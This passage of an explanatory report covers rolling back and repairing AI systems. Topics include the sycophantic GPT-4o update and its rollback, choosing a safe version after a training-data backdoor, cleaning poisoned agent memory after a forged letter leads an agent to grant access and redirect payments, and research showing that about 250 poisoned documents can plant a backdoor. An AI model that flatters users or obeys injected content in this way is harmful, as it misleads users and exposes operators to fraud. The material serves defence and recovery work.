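The provider then moves traffic to the restored version in steps, so that it can stop if something else breaks. If it doesn't have enough idle machines to run two full copies of the service, it converts the machines in batches. For example, converting 5% at a time, with 50 minutes to load and 20 minutes to check each batch, takes about 23 hours. During that time some users still get the faulty version, and some conversations begin on one version and continue on the other.

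Responders keep monitoring the service after a rollback, because the old version may encounter requests, tools or data that didn't exist when it last ran. They also keep the withdrawn version in quarantine.

### Why the old weights alone may not restore the old behaviour

A prompt that developers have tuned for one model may not suit another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this effect in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Using the same two prompts throughout, they had successive versions of several models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then compared the grades with those of human assessors. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model check how well the passage answered a list of questions.

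On one of their two test sets, Yu and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of grades that matched the human ones from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the question-based prompt. They studied upgrades, but the effect of a rollback can also depend on the prompt. If a provider rewrites its prompt for a new model and later restores only the old weights, it runs a combination that nobody has tested.

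Serving software can also change a model's answers. Yu and colleagues note that commercial providers use hidden techniques to speed up or divide the work, and that these can make the same model's answers vary. In their own check, the share of matching grades varied by only less than 0.1% across three runs of each Gemini model. But repeated runs of a service that is working normally can't show what a serious serving fault would do. The 2025 bugs at Anthropic damaged answers even though the weights stayed the same.

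### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated it. Engineers trained the model on good example responses and then used reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

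The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

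Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that staff called this candidate HH and that people who tried it were more likely to come back each day.

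Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Either way, the release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the testers' impression, and OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers.

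The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. According to Fortune, all free users were back on the older version by Tuesday afternoon. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that everyone was back on it by late Tuesday.

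### The quick patch and the rollback

The Sunday patch changed only the model's standing instructions, or system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after. The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one instructed it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

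An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt and called the new one an antidote. The company later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. If responders had accepted the first explanation, they might have changed only the prompt and left the retrained weights in use.

A prompt patch is fast because it replaces a short text and doesn't require reloading the model. But the tendency that training put into the weights remains, and the new prompt may not suppress it every time, whereas the rollback removed those weights from service.

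The patch can cause problems after a rollback, because an instruction strong enough to restrain a very sycophantic model may make a less sycophantic one cold or argumentative. Responders therefore have to decide whether to remove the patch when they restore the older model, and test the combination they choose.

### What has to be true for a rollback to restore safety

An operator can assume that a rollback has made a system safe again only if the earlier version was sound, the fault lies in a part that has stored versions, the system's surroundings have not changed since that version last ran, and no part of the fault remains elsewhere. If any of these conditions is false, a rollback may still reduce harm.

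The GPT-4o rollback is a reason not to presume that an earlier version is sound. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI went no further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

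OpenAI says GG was more balanced than HH, so the rollback probably reduced the sycophancy. But the company's release process included no sycophancy test that could establish that GG was acceptable. OpenAI had introduced the new ratings signal in the April update, so that signal can't explain why the March version was sycophantic. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, questioned the repair a week after the rollback in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). Futurism quotes him as saying that the sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that the company might even have over-corrected. OpenAI has published no direct comparison of GG with earlier versions that would show how sycophantic GG still was.

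Rollback works only if the fault lies in a versioned part of the system, so it fails when the cause is outside the operator's control. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant looks up doses in an outside database, and the database's owner switches from milligrams to micrograms. The assistant reads the new numbers as milligrams and gives doses that are a thousand times too large. Restoring an earlier model, prompt or filter won't fix the mistake, which will continue until someone corrects the connection to the database.

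A model version that was safe when it was tested can be unsafe to restore if the system around it has since changed. Suppose a bank tested a model in March that could only answer questions, and in May gave the service a tool for issuing refunds. If the bank rolls back from a newer model to the March version in June, the March version will be able to pay out money, which nobody has tested it doing. The bank should either remove the refund tool when it rolls back or test the March version with the tool first.

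The effects of a fault can also survive a rollback. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A restored model that reads a long conversation full of flattery may keep flattering the user. Restoring an agent's memory or reversing its actions is a separate task from rolling back the model. If developers train a later model on the ratings that users gave while HH was running, they may reward the same flattery again.

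### Choosing a version when the date of compromise is uncertain

After a compromise, the provider may know when somebody noticed it but not when it began. The newest backup is then a poor choice because it is the most likely to contain the attacker's changes.

Suppose a retailer retrains its customer-service model every month on recent conversations. On 9 June a customer reports that an odd phrase makes the assistant approve any refund. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The retailer keeps its access logs for 60 days, so they begin on 10 April. Investigators find in the logs that someone used an employee's account to alter training files on 2 May. They also find that the employee's password appeared in a leaked list on 28 March.

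| Version | Training data fixed on | Released on | Position in the timeline | Obeys the odd phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | 10 March | Before the password leaked | No |
| 2 | 6 April | 14 April | After the leak, before the logs begin | No |
| 3 | 4 May | 12 May | After the known tampering | Yes |
| 4 | 1 June | 8 June | After the known tampering | Yes |

The newest backup is a copy of version 4, made the day before the discovery, and it contains the backdoor. Version 3 also contains the backdoor, but it ran for almost four weeks without a complaint, so a team that chose a version by the date of the first complaint would restore it.

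Version 2 is harder to judge. Its training data predate the known tampering, and it ignores the odd phrase. But an attacker could have used the leaked password from 28 March, and no logs cover the days up to 6 April, so the attacker could have planted a different trigger that nobody has found. Version 1 is safer because it predates the leak, but it is three months old.

The retailer can weigh the two by estimating the expected cost of restoring each:

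expected cost = q × H + D

Here q is the probability that the version contains tampering, H is the harm if it does, and D is the extra cost of running an older version. Suppose H is £500,000. For version 2, q is 10% and D is zero, so the expected cost is £50,000. For version 1, q is 1% and D is £30,000, so the expected cost is £35,000. The retailer should restore version 1. If it then compares version 2's training files with an independent copy and finds no unexplained changes, it may lower q for version 2 to 2%. That reduces version 2's expected cost to £10,000, and the retailer can move to it. The two versions would have the same expected cost if q for version 2 were 7%. The probabilities are guesses, but the retailer can use the calculation to work out how confident it must be in version 2 before using it.

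Responders choosing a version to restore need to know when an attacker could last have influenced it. For poisoned training data, that is the day the developer finalized the data, which may be weeks before release. If the attacker could alter stored weights, even an old checkpoint is suspect until responders check its fingerprint against a record the attacker could not reach.

Tests can narrow the choice if responders know how to provoke the fault. If they have 16 stored versions and know the newest is bad, they can find the first bad version in four tests by testing one in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeating. This works only if the fault persisted in every version after it first appeared. A trait that grows over several updates, as sycophancy seems to have done in GPT-4o, has no clear starting point, so responders have to decide how much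 of it they will accept.

Responders also need to run the same test on every version. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. It stores a fixed test set with a fingerprint and runs all versions on it. In a trial with four versions and 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 harmful changes in behaviour, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some newer versions performed better overall but failed more often on inputs where the decision should have stayed the same. The trial was small, and a classifier is easier to score than a chatbot, but the method still gives responders better evidence than release-day reports based on tests that have since changed.

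### Rollback compared with fixing forward

Rolling back requires less understanding of the fault than releasing a corrected model does, because responders need to know that the older version lacks the fault but not which training change caused it. The older version also has a history of real use, whereas a corrected model has none and may have new faults. A rollback is therefore usually the better first response when a sound version is available and the harm is continuing.

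Fixing forward is better when no sound version exists or when restoring the old one would take away too much. A developer can also use one method after the other. While restoring GG, OpenAI was also testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. GPT-5 thus did more for this problem than the rollback had, but it came more than three months later.

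A rollback also breaks answers that the newer model got right. Suppose the old version answers 70% of questions correctly and the new one 75%, and the upgrade broke 4% of answers that had been right. It must then have corrected 9% that had been wrong. A rollback recovers the 4% but loses the 9%. This can still be worthwhile if the mistakes the upgrade introduced are more dangerous than the ones it fixed.

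Operators may be able to use both versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for answers that small open models got right before an upgrade and wrong after it. Such reversals were common. On one set of programming problems, the old version in each pair solved between 43 and 125, and the new version failed on 10 to 17 of those. They then tried to predict the reversals from signals such as the new model's confidence or how far the two versions disagreed, so that a system could send risky requests to the old model.

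Confidence was the strongest signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement more often helped on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu present their selective fallback as a proof of concept. The operator has to keep both models running and have access to their internal calculations, and customers of closed models usually lack that access. The method also addresses ordinary mistakes, whereas a backdoored model might give a harmful answer with full confidence.

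An old version may lack later security fixes. If the provider trained the newer model to resist a jailbreak, a rollback makes the service vulnerable to it again. The provider can keep the current filters in front of the old weights, but it has to test that combination. An attacker may want an old, weak version back, so the provider needs to protect the power to order a rollback.

Applications may also depend on the newer model. A law firm that has begun sending 300-page contracts to its assistant will get errors if the old version accepts only 100 pages. Other programs may rely on the way the new version formats answers or calls tools. If an operator rents its model, the old version may no longer be available. OpenAI, for example, gives organisations access to selected older models only for a limited transition period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). An operator should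 therefore check how long its fallback will remain available, and test its applications on it before an emergency.

### How users' reliance limits the choice

OpenAI discovered in August 2025 how strongly some people depended on a particular version. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it also withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT users had no transition period. Their old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers kept their access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

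Users complained that GPT-5 was worse for creative work, role-play and emotional conversation. One user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was again available by default to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

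OpenAI restored GPT-4o because users wanted it, only days after acknowledging that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The decision was partly defensible, because suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can hurt someone who has come to rely on it for support, even if the replacement would have been safer for them from the start. But some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the most exposed to its faults.

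In September OpenAI tried to reduce the risk without removing GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Users who selected the restored GPT-4o were therefore no longer guaranteed that it would write every answer. Paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o could not turn this off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and some accused the company of overriding their choice.

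On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate reliance on GPT-4o, because it may be a share of all ChatGPT users, including the many free users who could not select the model. Of the 800 million weekly users that the New York Times reported in 2025, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people.

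OpenAI gave business and education customers more time, until 3 April, to move the custom assistants they had built on GPT-4o, and it kept the model available through the API (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A company with its own software could therefore return to GPT-4o after the model was removed from ChatGPT, but an ordinary subscriber could not.

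## Undoing what an AI agent has remembered and done

Rolling back the model behind an AI agent can change what the agent does next, but it doesn't restore the agent's notes and files or undo its past actions. A chatbot that only answers questions keeps little beyond the current conversation, so a user can often get rid of a problem by starting a new chat. An agent may have worked for days with other people's systems, and its operator controls only some of the places where the results are stored.

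### Where an agent's state is kept

An agent's state includes its long-term memory and its conversation history, which holds the instructions, answers and tool results that the model reads before choosing its next step. The agent also writes files, uses credentials, may create new credentials, and may pass its conclusions to other agents with their own memories. Its payments, messages and database changes exist outside the agent.

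*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the state of the outside world. An operator can always truncate the context, because it is only data, but can reverse only some kinds of action in the outside world. Even the agent's own state is hard to restore fully, because most products save only part of it.

An agent checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state, not of a model's weights. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five products that make such checkpoints. LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the progress of the work, but not the files the agent is editing. Hermes and Cline save those files. When Hermes restores them, it rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation, while Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B copies the agent's whole sandbox, including running programs. None of the five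 can restore another person's mailbox or bank account.

### Restoring, compensating and accepting

Restoring state means putting back a saved copy, such as yesterday's memory or the old contents of a file. A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't be erased, as a refund offsets a payment. Neither works for some effects. If a stranger has read a confidential document, the operator can only limit further harm, for example by warning the people it concerns.

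El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that can restore the outside system's previous state using only the information it has then. The same action can therefore be reversible for one agent and irreversible for another. For example, an agent that overwrites a customer's phone number can undo the change if it saved the old number, but not if nobody did.

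### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to deal with its suppliers. At step 25, the agent reads a forged letter, attached to an email, saying that a firm called Northgate now collects payments for the supplier Hale Foods. The agent stores the claim in its memory as a fact. It then copies the claim into a weekly summary and passes it to a second agent that schedules payments. At step 40, the software saves a checkpoint.

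At step 45 the agent creates a key that lets Northgate into the ordering system. At step 47 it replaces Hale's bank details in the supplier database with Northgate's, and at step 52 it emails Northgate a list of Hale's unpaid invoices. An accountant discovers the fraud at step 60.

If the wholesaler restores the checkpoint from step 40, the false note comes back, because it was written 15 steps earlier. The rollback changes nothing outside the agent, so the key, the new bank details and the email remain. The agent loses its record of everything after step 40. It still has a reason to give Northgate access but no record of having done so, so it may create a second key and send the email again. The rollback also destroys information that responders need, unless they copied the logs first.

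If the software also kept a checkpoint from step 24, restoring it would remove the false note and the summary, along with any useful work the agent did after that step. But the forged letter would still be in the mailbox, where the agent might read it again, and the second agent would still have its own copy of the claim. El Hamraoui and colleagues deal with the risk of rereading by giving the restarted agent a record of what went wrong. Responders can also remove the letter.

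| What changed | After restoring step 40 | After restoring step 24 | What the wholesaler still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False note in memory (step 25) | Present | Gone | Remove the forged letter |
| Second agent's copy of the claim | Present | Present | Remove it and check what that agent did |
| Northgate's key (step 45) | Works, but the agent has no record of it | Works, but the agent has no record of it | Cancel it and find out what Northgate read |
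| Bank details (step 47) | Wrong | Wrong | Put the old details back and try to recover any payments |
| Email (step 52) | Northgate has it | Northgate has it | Warn Hale Foods |

Responders can do the work in the last column only if they have a log that the rollback doesn't touch. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends that every outside effect be linked to the records that justified it. The accountant could then start from the forged letter and find the key, the database change and the email, instead of searching everything the agent did after step 25.

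### Why a faithful restoration can leave an agent insecure

The problem at step 40 would occur even if the software restored the checkpoint perfectly. Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because security depends on relationships between parts that a rollback may separate. For instance, a test result applies only to the tested version of the file.

The researchers ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks on all five products, for a total of 1,735 runs. AI agents recorded every run, worked out which steps depended on which data, and used fixed rules to predict what a rollback would break. To test these predictions, the researchers' software then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and, where necessary, repeated the later steps. The table gives the share of runs in which each failure occurred.

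| Failure after a rollback | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent keeps a record that it approved a file, but the file returns to an unapproved version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | A passed test sits beside the code from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | An old list of recipients includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
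| The repeated steps turn out differently | A random test that found a defect misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| The agent loses its record of an outside effect | A new key stays active, but nobody keeps track of it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted data as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Many ordinary errors meet that definition, so the first figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks let an attacker in. They built attacks from a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked, but they assumed the agent was already following instructions written by the attacker. The 2.3% is probably too low for agents in business use, since few of the benchmark tasks involved outside services. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has many more chances to lose track of a payment.

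E2B copies files and running programs at the same moment, so it had none of the failures caused by missing or mismatched internal parts. It still had failures that involved the outside world or repeated steps. A larger checkpoint therefore helps only inside the sandbox.

In separate demonstrations on three of the products, Wu and colleagues got an agent to release malicious code based on a genuine check of a clean version, forward mail from a real mailbox instead of a test one, and pay an invoice twice on one approval. They didn't have to alter a checkpoint or forge an approval.

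If an agent is interrupted between making a payment and recording it, it may later pay twice or not at all, depending on which step came first. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, interrupting each one between the action and the record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The test forced an interruption at the worst moment in every workflow, so these figures don't measure how often such interruptions occur.

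The remedy has to involve the outside service. A payment service, for example, can accept a unique number with each request and treat a second request with the same number as a repeat of the first. The number has to stay the same after a rollback. If the wholesaler's agent generated a new number after returning to step 40, the ordering system would issue Northgate a second key. The system could recognise the repeat if the agent derived the number from something stable, such as the supplier's account and the purpose of the key.

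### Removing false content from memory

An operator can restore an agent's whole memory to an earlier state or remove only the false entries. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores the whole memory. The system saves a snapshot each time the agent writes to its long-term memory, and a user can ask for an earlier one in ordinary language. The wholesaler could use it to restore the agent's memory from step 24, but would lose every true note the agent had made since then. The system doesn't attempt to undo effects on outside services.

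Removing only the false entries keeps more of the agent's work, but it is less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case the agent came across false content during an ordinary task. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it also led to the harmful result defined for that case. The researchers then asked each agent with a poisoned memory to clean it up, without naming the false content.

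A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the false content and kept every good memory it was supposed to keep. The agents managed this in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Success rates differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between a product's built-in memory and an alternative. An AI judge scored the results and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences between systems mean little.

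A record of where each note came from makes removal easier. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, reports a small test of seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. It scores them by

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

Here ER is the share of false content removed, UR is the share of useful content kept, and RR measures how well the store prevents the false content from returning. Each runs from 0 to 1. Wiping the memory scores zero because it keeps nothing useful, and doing nothing also scores zero because it removes nothing false. A procedure that removed 80% of the false content, kept 90% of the useful content and had an RR of 0.75 would score 0.64.

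The best procedure in the test, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, also scored 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of poisoned entry. In the fifth kind, a true note from a trusted source also contained a false instruction, and no automatic procedure could remove the instruction without destroying the true part. If the wholesaler's agent had written "Hale delivers on Tuesdays and takes payment through Northgate", deleting the note would also lose the delivery day. The *memorywire* recovery tool quarantines such entries so that a person can separate the true part from the false.

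Responders can stop a memory entry from affecting answers without deleting it. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers removed the poisoned entry from the material the agent retrieved for a question, and most of the wrong answers became clean. An operator can therefore block a suspect entry at once and decide later whether to delete it.

### Finding what grew from the false content

Blocking the original note is not enough if the agent has already derived other records from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the places where a single memory may leave traces, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, and stores it shares with others. *MemoryDojo* (2026) proposes measuring this by counting the later sessions in which an agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, a newer entry with the same content, or both. If the agent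 retrieves only newer entries in many sessions, deleting the original will do little.

Undoing what an agent has remembered and done is hardest in self-evolving agents, which turn their experience into reusable notes, skills, rules or changes to their own model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on such agents and related systems. They argue that responders can judge a rollback complete only for the items they have found that derive from the faulty one. Responders should therefore report which of these items they repaired and tested, which stores they could not inspect, and how much doubt remains.

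Suppose the forged letter has eight descendants in the wholesaler's systems, and the team finds and repairs six. It has repaired every descendant it knows about but only 75% of those that exist, and it can't calculate that percentage because it doesn't know about the other two. A search for copies of a model's weights has the same weakness, but the descendants an agent creates are harder to recognise because a summary may express the false claim in entirely different words.

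Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend that responders quarantine suspect items and record how they are related before deleting anything. If the wholesaler deletes the false note first, it may lose the only link to the second agent's copy. Blocking a harmful action leaves its cause in place. A filter might stop the email to Northgate at step 52 while the false note stays in memory and influences a later task.

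There is little evidence that anyone can reliably repair descendants. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe SafeEvolve, a system that retires risky skills. In its tests, the agents never retrieved a retired skill, but the tests didn't cover other material the agents had derived from those skills. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier research that calls verified forgetting (proof that an agent no longer retains something) an open problem.

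### Compensating actions and their limits

To undo effects outside the agent, engineers can borrow the saga pattern, a database method from 1987. It divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions taken and uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse them.

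Undoing actions in reverse order is important when one action depends on another. A shop has to refund a customer before it closes the account that will receive the refund. In the wholesaler's case the actions are independent, so responders should start with the most urgent task, cancelling Northgate's key, because Northgate can use it at any moment. Strict reverse order would leave that task until last.

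Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that any rule allowing an agent to change an outside system should also specify how to reverse the change (compensation). Tallam identifies the moment a request leaves the operator's system as the last point at which the operator can stop it without having to compensate. But current agent software falls furthest short of the architecture in rollback, and Tallam tested only the part that decides permissions.

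Some actions have no adequate compensation. The wholesaler can send a second email asking Northgate to ignore the first, but Northgate will still have the list of invoices. Tallam would have operators classify every action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. Other actions can be reversed only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services offer an "undo" for each request and state its conditions, such as a deadline, in their first reply. If a bank allows payments to be recalled for 24 hours, a fraudulent payment discovered on the third day can no longer be reversed.

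Saving an agent's state before each risky action takes storage and time, and both grow with the amount of text the agent is working with. Saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint reduces both.

Compensation is hardest when other people or agents are working on the same data. Suppose a colleague corrects Hale's delivery address at step 55, in the same record as the bank details. If responders restore the whole record as it stood at step 46, they erase the correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with text files that somebody edited after the agent had. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials. A method that compared and merged the versions kept the later edit in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to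 a person.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in other tools. Deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the recommended way to undo a change restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Checking only that the old state is back will therefore miss some of the damage, so responders also have to check that later legitimate work has survived.

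A compromised agent should not plan its own repair, because it may consult the same false note. El Hamraoui and colleagues make this a design requirement for their recovery module, which is separate from the main agent. The module doesn't yet carry out compensating actions. It rolls back the conversation if the agent has only read data since the drift began, and refers the case to a person if the agent has changed anything.

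### Requiring approval for irreversible actions

Because undoing an action is uncertain, some researchers propose that an agent should act alone only when its action is reversible, and ask a person otherwise. An operator can apply this rule in advance, without predicting whether a particular action will go wrong. It also focuses human attention on the actions that can't be undone.

Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly reversible only if the agent has a complete record of the previous state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. They assigned 536 tools from 20 servers to five classes. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to software.

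| Class | What it means | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact previous state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or the action affects access or credentials | Ask each time | 39 |
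| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | 115 |

Only 31 of the 203 tools that change something, about 15%, are restorable. For these tools, the rule is therefore close to a much older one, which lets an agent read freely but requires it to ask before writing.

The classification is open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The sample included all 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, but he gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might see a change. One author's review can't establish which ratings are right, but it shows that people can disagree about reversibility even with written definitions.

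Tool makers could classify their own tools, and many already attach hints such as "read-only". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and compared the results for 481 tools. The results differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference would change whether the agent had to ask. An operator also has to trust the maker, since a malicious tool can carry a false hint.

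Waghmare and Sufi measured how many approvals several rules would require by applying them to recorded agent runs, including 1,209 without any attack. Asking before every write would have required 1,895 approvals in those runs, and a rule based on their classes would have required 1,891. Both rules covered the same 18 of the 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. A stricter version of the class-based rule, which also treated visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak, covered all 29 and required 1,904 approvals.

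The security gain thus came from the check on web visits, and the reversibility classes saved almost no approvals. The runs used a single, older model, and no person approved or refused anything. Agents that edit private files with a full version history might benefit more, because more of their changes could be undone.

The 1,904 approvals for 1,209 runs average about 1.6 per run. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would need about 260 staff hours a day for approvals if each took one minute. People who handle that many requests may stop reading them carefully, and then the approvals give little protection.

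Reversibility is also a poor measure of harm, because a change can hurt a patient before anyone undoes it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep separate limits on severity and permission. In the wholesaler's case, the rule would have required approval for Northgate's key and for the email, but probably not for the note at step 25, because the agent could restore its own memory. A manager who saw only a request to create a key for "Hale's payment agent" might well have approved it. If the request had also shown that the claim came from an unverified attachment, the manager would have had a reason to telephone Hale first.

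## Repairing a model when no earlier version can be trusted

The retailer whose refund assistant contained a backdoor could restore version 1, because that version's training data predated the leaked password. Suppose instead that every stored version approves the refund when investigators try the odd phrase, and so does the open model that the retailer downloaded from another company and built its assistant on. The fault is then older than anything in the retailer's records, so the retailer has no earlier version to restore. An operator that has old versions but can't date the fault is in nearly the same position.

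Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to make it answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Post-training usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Operators often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes. A fault from pretraining can carry over into every later checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

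Five remedies remain, ordered roughly by how much the operator must spend or give up, from least to most. The operator can block the behaviour with a filter, fine-tune the model to behave differently, edit the weights to remove a behaviour or ability, retrain from an early checkpoint on cleaned data, or retire the model. Retirement comes last because the operator loses everything the model could do, but it may come first if a good replacement exists. An operator that rents its model can usually only filter it, fine-tune it if the provider allows that, or replace it.

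### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training material to change a model's behaviour. To create a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which a rare phrase always comes before a certain kind of text. Training adjusts the weights to make each next token in the data more likely. In the poisoned documents the phrase is the best clue to what follows, so the model learns the connection. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the connection, and tests that omit the phrase don't reveal the backdoor.

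*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so a backdoored model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without post-training.

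At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, although 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, but the backdoor was about as strong in both. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

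The result doesn't show that 250 documents can make a commercial assistant dangerous. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a more complicated behaviour might need more poison. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. A language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they trained the model further on clean text alone. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, they did produce a harmful behaviour, in which a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

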